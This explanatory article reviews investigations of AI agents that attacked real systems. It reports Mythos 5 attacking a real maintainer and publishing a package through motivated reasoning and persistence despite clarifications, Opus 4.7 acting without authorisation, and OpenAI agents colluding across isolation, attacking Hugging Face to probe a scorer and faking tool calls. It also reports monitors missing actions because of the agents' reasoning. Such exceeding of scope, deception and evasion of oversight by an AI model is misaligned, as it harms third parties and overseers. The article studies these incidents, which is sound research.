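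All these investigators had transcripts with the chain of thought, tool calls and tool results, although some of METR's had gaps. Anthropic and AISI could also rerun the models, and Anthropic could read their activations. METR could not run the model behind most of the OpenAI agents.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained the Opus 4.6 incident. The company noticed that set only while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

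### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. The prompts had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In their reasoning, the agents often called the internet a simulation or part of the exercise, and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed those targets were simulated.

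In September it took this back, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". AISI had said more cautiously in August that it could not yet be certain when its agent understood that its actions were real.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognized from the tool outputs that it was acting on a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its chain of thought for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It treated the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address the question for 27%.

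So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the copies were answering a direct question while the agent was volunteering remarks. The agent had also read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to doubt what it saw. That reason should have weakened as evidence accumulated, but the agent's remarks expressed more doubt over time.

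Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 40% after a compaction some 300 actions later. Investigators who questioned the agent at only one point could have reached very different conclusions depending on the point they chose.

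The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Anthropic argues that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of a belief. But the model could have had no settled belief and produced a new estimate each time.

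### When the stated belief changed and the action did not

In a more direct test, Anthropic ran replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, editing the preceding tool output to make the system look more real, for instance by adding genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took harmful actions stayed near 45%.

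Weakening the model's belief that everything was simulated did not make the attack less common, as it should have if the attack depended on that belief. When a stronger edit made the tool output state outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Both results would fit an agent that stopped only when it was certain of doing harm. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and calls the slanted reading of the evidence biased reasoning.

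Anthropic also suspected that the agent continued partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped in replays without this reminder, but it stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context. That figure fell to 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of the model's own turns followed the reminder.

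Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. The reminder may also have had less effect because more text followed it, whatever that text contained. Filling the gap with unrelated text would distinguish between the two explanations.

The measured effect of an instruction depends heavily on where investigators insert it. The replays also kept the agent's earlier harmful steps, which may have led it to continue the behaviour, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment with removed hints.

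The activation readings added little, and Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of those, a natural language autoencoder's descriptions contained a "this is real" signal that was absent from the nearby text. The template lens found words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched comparison.

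The autoencoder also described rationalisation in 103 of the 2,430 replies in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was arguing for continuing in those replies, so "building a justification" may simply describe the text.

### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

The research model's practice target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model then used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, decided it was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

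Anthropic replayed this run from the moment the agent recognised the company, for up to ten actions each time, and the agent backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when a fictitious name replaced the real one. Recognising the company therefore seems to have contributed to the decision to stop, but it was rarely enough. The transcript by itself suggests instead that the agent stops once it understands what it is doing.

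The agent might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 more actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it had a much larger effect. The model stopped in every replay where the inserted opening said the situation was real, and in none where it said the situation was simulated. With a neutral opening, the model stopped in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% when nothing was inserted. The 14% rate is the better baseline for judging the other two openings because it includes any effect of inserting text itself.

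In another edit, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model then quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The lack of an accepted way out may therefore have helped cause the attack, a possibility the transcript alone would not have shown. The Opus 4.6 incident fits this explanation, since that agent tried to abort its task eight times and a fault in the testing software prevented it.

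The research model had also read its evidence selectively. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of what it found during its deliberation to be signs of a real internet, while its own reasoning described 31% that way. When Anthropic asked about this, every answer the model gave admitted at least some bias. These admissions are weak evidence, like the confession Lemkin obtained from his coding agent, because the question had already listed the ways the model's reasoning looked one-sided.

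### Real, or permitted?

Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation, because its reasoning openly described the target as a real company. Asked whether it was dealing with one, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. Anthropic therefore edited the transcript in ways that bore on either the company's reality or the agent's permission:

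| Change to the transcript | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with more intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

(The more intrusive actions were changing data, trying to get around a login, and scanning the system.)

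This is the clearest result in Anthropic's assessment, because the two explanations predicted different outcomes and only one set of edits changed the behaviour. Anthropic concludes that the agent's actions depended on a belief that it was authorised. But a notice forbidding access is also an instruction, so the same figures would fit an agent that never considered permission and did whatever nobody had forbidden. The agent's reasoning fits this second reading better, since it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model answered every time that it had none.

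### Replaying from an edited summary

In some runs at AISI, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But AISI found the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the prompt could not be the whole explanation.

The attempted attack on the open-source project raised the same question as Anthropic's incidents, because Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulated character. AISI announced the results on 23 October.

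The researchers restarted the agent from a summary of its work instead of restoring the whole run. They used the agent's ordinary compaction process to summarize its work up to just before it submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary, gave it to the model as its context and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second language model without internet access simulated the tool results, using information from the original transcripts where it could.

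With this method, investigators can add a fact as though the agent had learned it earlier, without inserting a message that looks out of place. The summary also replaces the agent's earlier steps but keeps the plan they led to. The disadvantage is that the replay is less faithful to the original run. The original summary described real people as simulated, and the researchers neutralised that wording in every version they tested, so even the version with no further edits was not an exact replay. The invented tool results added another difference from the original run.

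The researchers wrote 16 clarifications for the summary. Some removed or corrected details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. Others stated that the attack would affect real people or that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope. The researchers ran each model 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16.

With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which makes the true rate probably at least 89%. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

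They then added a section telling the agent not to attack the maintainer, under a heading that included "DO NOT ATTACK". The agent continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition clearly worked better than the facts had, though with so few runs the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%. The summary still listed the attack among its next steps, so the model was reading contradictory text. Such a rule usually comes from the system prompt or the user, and the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat it there.

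Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked after answering yes. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. They compiled 15 kinds of argument that they judged invalid. The most common was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant was a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model they tested, including less capable Anthropic models, and its invalid arguments all supported the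 view that the maintainer was simulated.

That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was simulated were likely to be worse. A different check is more convincing. Mythos 5 stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on, and the researchers had Opus 5 judge whether new evidence could explain this. Opus 5 found that the tool results suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs and supported Mythos 5's view in only one.

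Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 from a separate incident, which makes the agreement more valuable. The two groups discussed their findings on AISI's incident as they worked, and Anthropic has also published its own analysis. AISI had no access to details of Mythos 5's training, so it could only suggest that training had favoured conclusions that allow a task to continue.

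### Why did newer models do better?

Both groups found that later Claude models behaved better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. In a simulated exercise at Anthropic, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

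Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible. Before releasing Mythos 5, it had removed a few training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't finish a task. It now considers this a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the half-trained version.

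AISI is less sure that the newer models are better aligned, because they are also better at recognising tests. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, but it came up much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models. The newer models may have behaved better because they suspected a test.

Anthropic's training experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between model generations, since both versions came from the same checkpoint. AISI's doubt remains, though, because the scores come from simulated scenarios, and the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising them.

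Replays from the transcripts of real incidents are less exposed to this problem, and their results are more mixed. Anthropic gave each model the context from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and let it take one turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But in replays of the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 did so about 38% of the time. A single turn in a context that another model wrote is also a limited test of how a model would behave by itself.

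### Reading 1,300 transcripts without the model

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR studying the attack on Hugging Face, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but the agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

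An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That ruled out replays, probing and questioning for almost all the agents, so the investigators had to infer motives by reading.

Wijk and colleagues had AI assistants read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive that appeared. The assistants found an interest in the scorer, the software that would grade the agents' work, in 97 transcripts, an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The assistants judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags in detail, and they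 consider these two motives hard to tell apart.

There is better evidence that the agents attacked another company to learn about the scorer than that they did it to find solutions. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any of their tasks, and could have passed by submitting it. They didn't because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the belief appears in both the agents' reasoning and their messages, and it gave them a reason to investigate the scorer even though they already had the answer. Many agents were also confident that their tasks had no solution, which makes it less likely that they were searching for one.

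The investigators also tested how complete their records were. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. These transcripts were a second, broader set that led to substantial revisions. The first set, supplied by OpenAI, had about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of intrusion.

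In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators acknowledge that a more thorough deception might have left no sign. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and didn't seem to be trying to alter their chain of thought.

Wijk and colleagues are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It overlooked a lot of data for one draft chart and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt they would have detected any.

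METR has a wider role in Anthropic's case, where it signed an agreement with the company to investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who may share confidential information. The findings above about those incidents are Anthropic's own.

### Removing one record at a time

Suppose each investigation had lost one kind of record and kept the rest. "Weaker" in this table means that investigators could still attempt the analysis, but from a less faithful starting point:

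| Finding | No chain of thought | No tool outputs | No checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 judged 79% of outputs to be signs of a real system | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Its reasoning during the run did so for about 1% of actions | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| Signs of realism changed its statements but not its actions | Weaker | Weaker | Lost |
| A scope reminder lost force within three turns | Weaker | Weaker | Lost |
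| "This is real" signals in 44 of 234 cases | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The research model's decision to stop recurred in 5.5% of replays | Weaker | Weaker | Lost |
| Mythos 5 continued its attack under 16 clarifications | Survives, given a summary | Survives, given a summary | Lost |
| OpenAI's agents wanted information about the scorer | Weaker | Survives | Survives |

Without the chain of thought, Anthropic could still have run most of its replays, but the contexts would have lacked the agent's earlier reasoning, which probably helped sustain the attack. AISI's method would have suffered less if a summary from the run had survived, because the summary replaces the earlier reasoning. But the researchers might not have known to test whether Mythos 5 thought its victims were simulated characters, since that idea came from what the model wrote. METR would have lost its tags but kept the agents'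 messages, which also mention the scorer.

Losing the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript would have helped one of Anthropic's automatic monitors flag more of the actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of them with the reasoning included, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake, and about 50% with the reasoning removed. But in the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm.

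If the tool outputs had gone missing instead, investigators would have known the agent's surroundings mainly from its own descriptions. Mythos 5 had described almost everything as simulated, so Anthropic might never have found the evidence that overturned its July account. The site that hosted the package and the companies involved could have confirmed that they were real, but their records could not have supplied the exact text for the fresh copies to judge or the autoencoder to process. In the OpenAI case, a separate copy of the message board would have shown much of what happened.

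Without the checkpoint, investigators could not have obtained any of the results that required running Mythos 5. Another model could still have judged whether the tool outputs looked real, as Opus 5 did for AISI, but that wouldn't have shown that Mythos 5 could do the same. Using a related model in the replays would have made the attack seem less typical of Mythos 5 than it was. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while the seven other released Claude models that Anthropic tried held back roughly 53% to 100% of the time.

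The research model's transcript would have misled people in the same direction. It would still have shown the agent recognising a real company and stopping, but nobody could have found out that the agent did so in only about one in eighteen replays.
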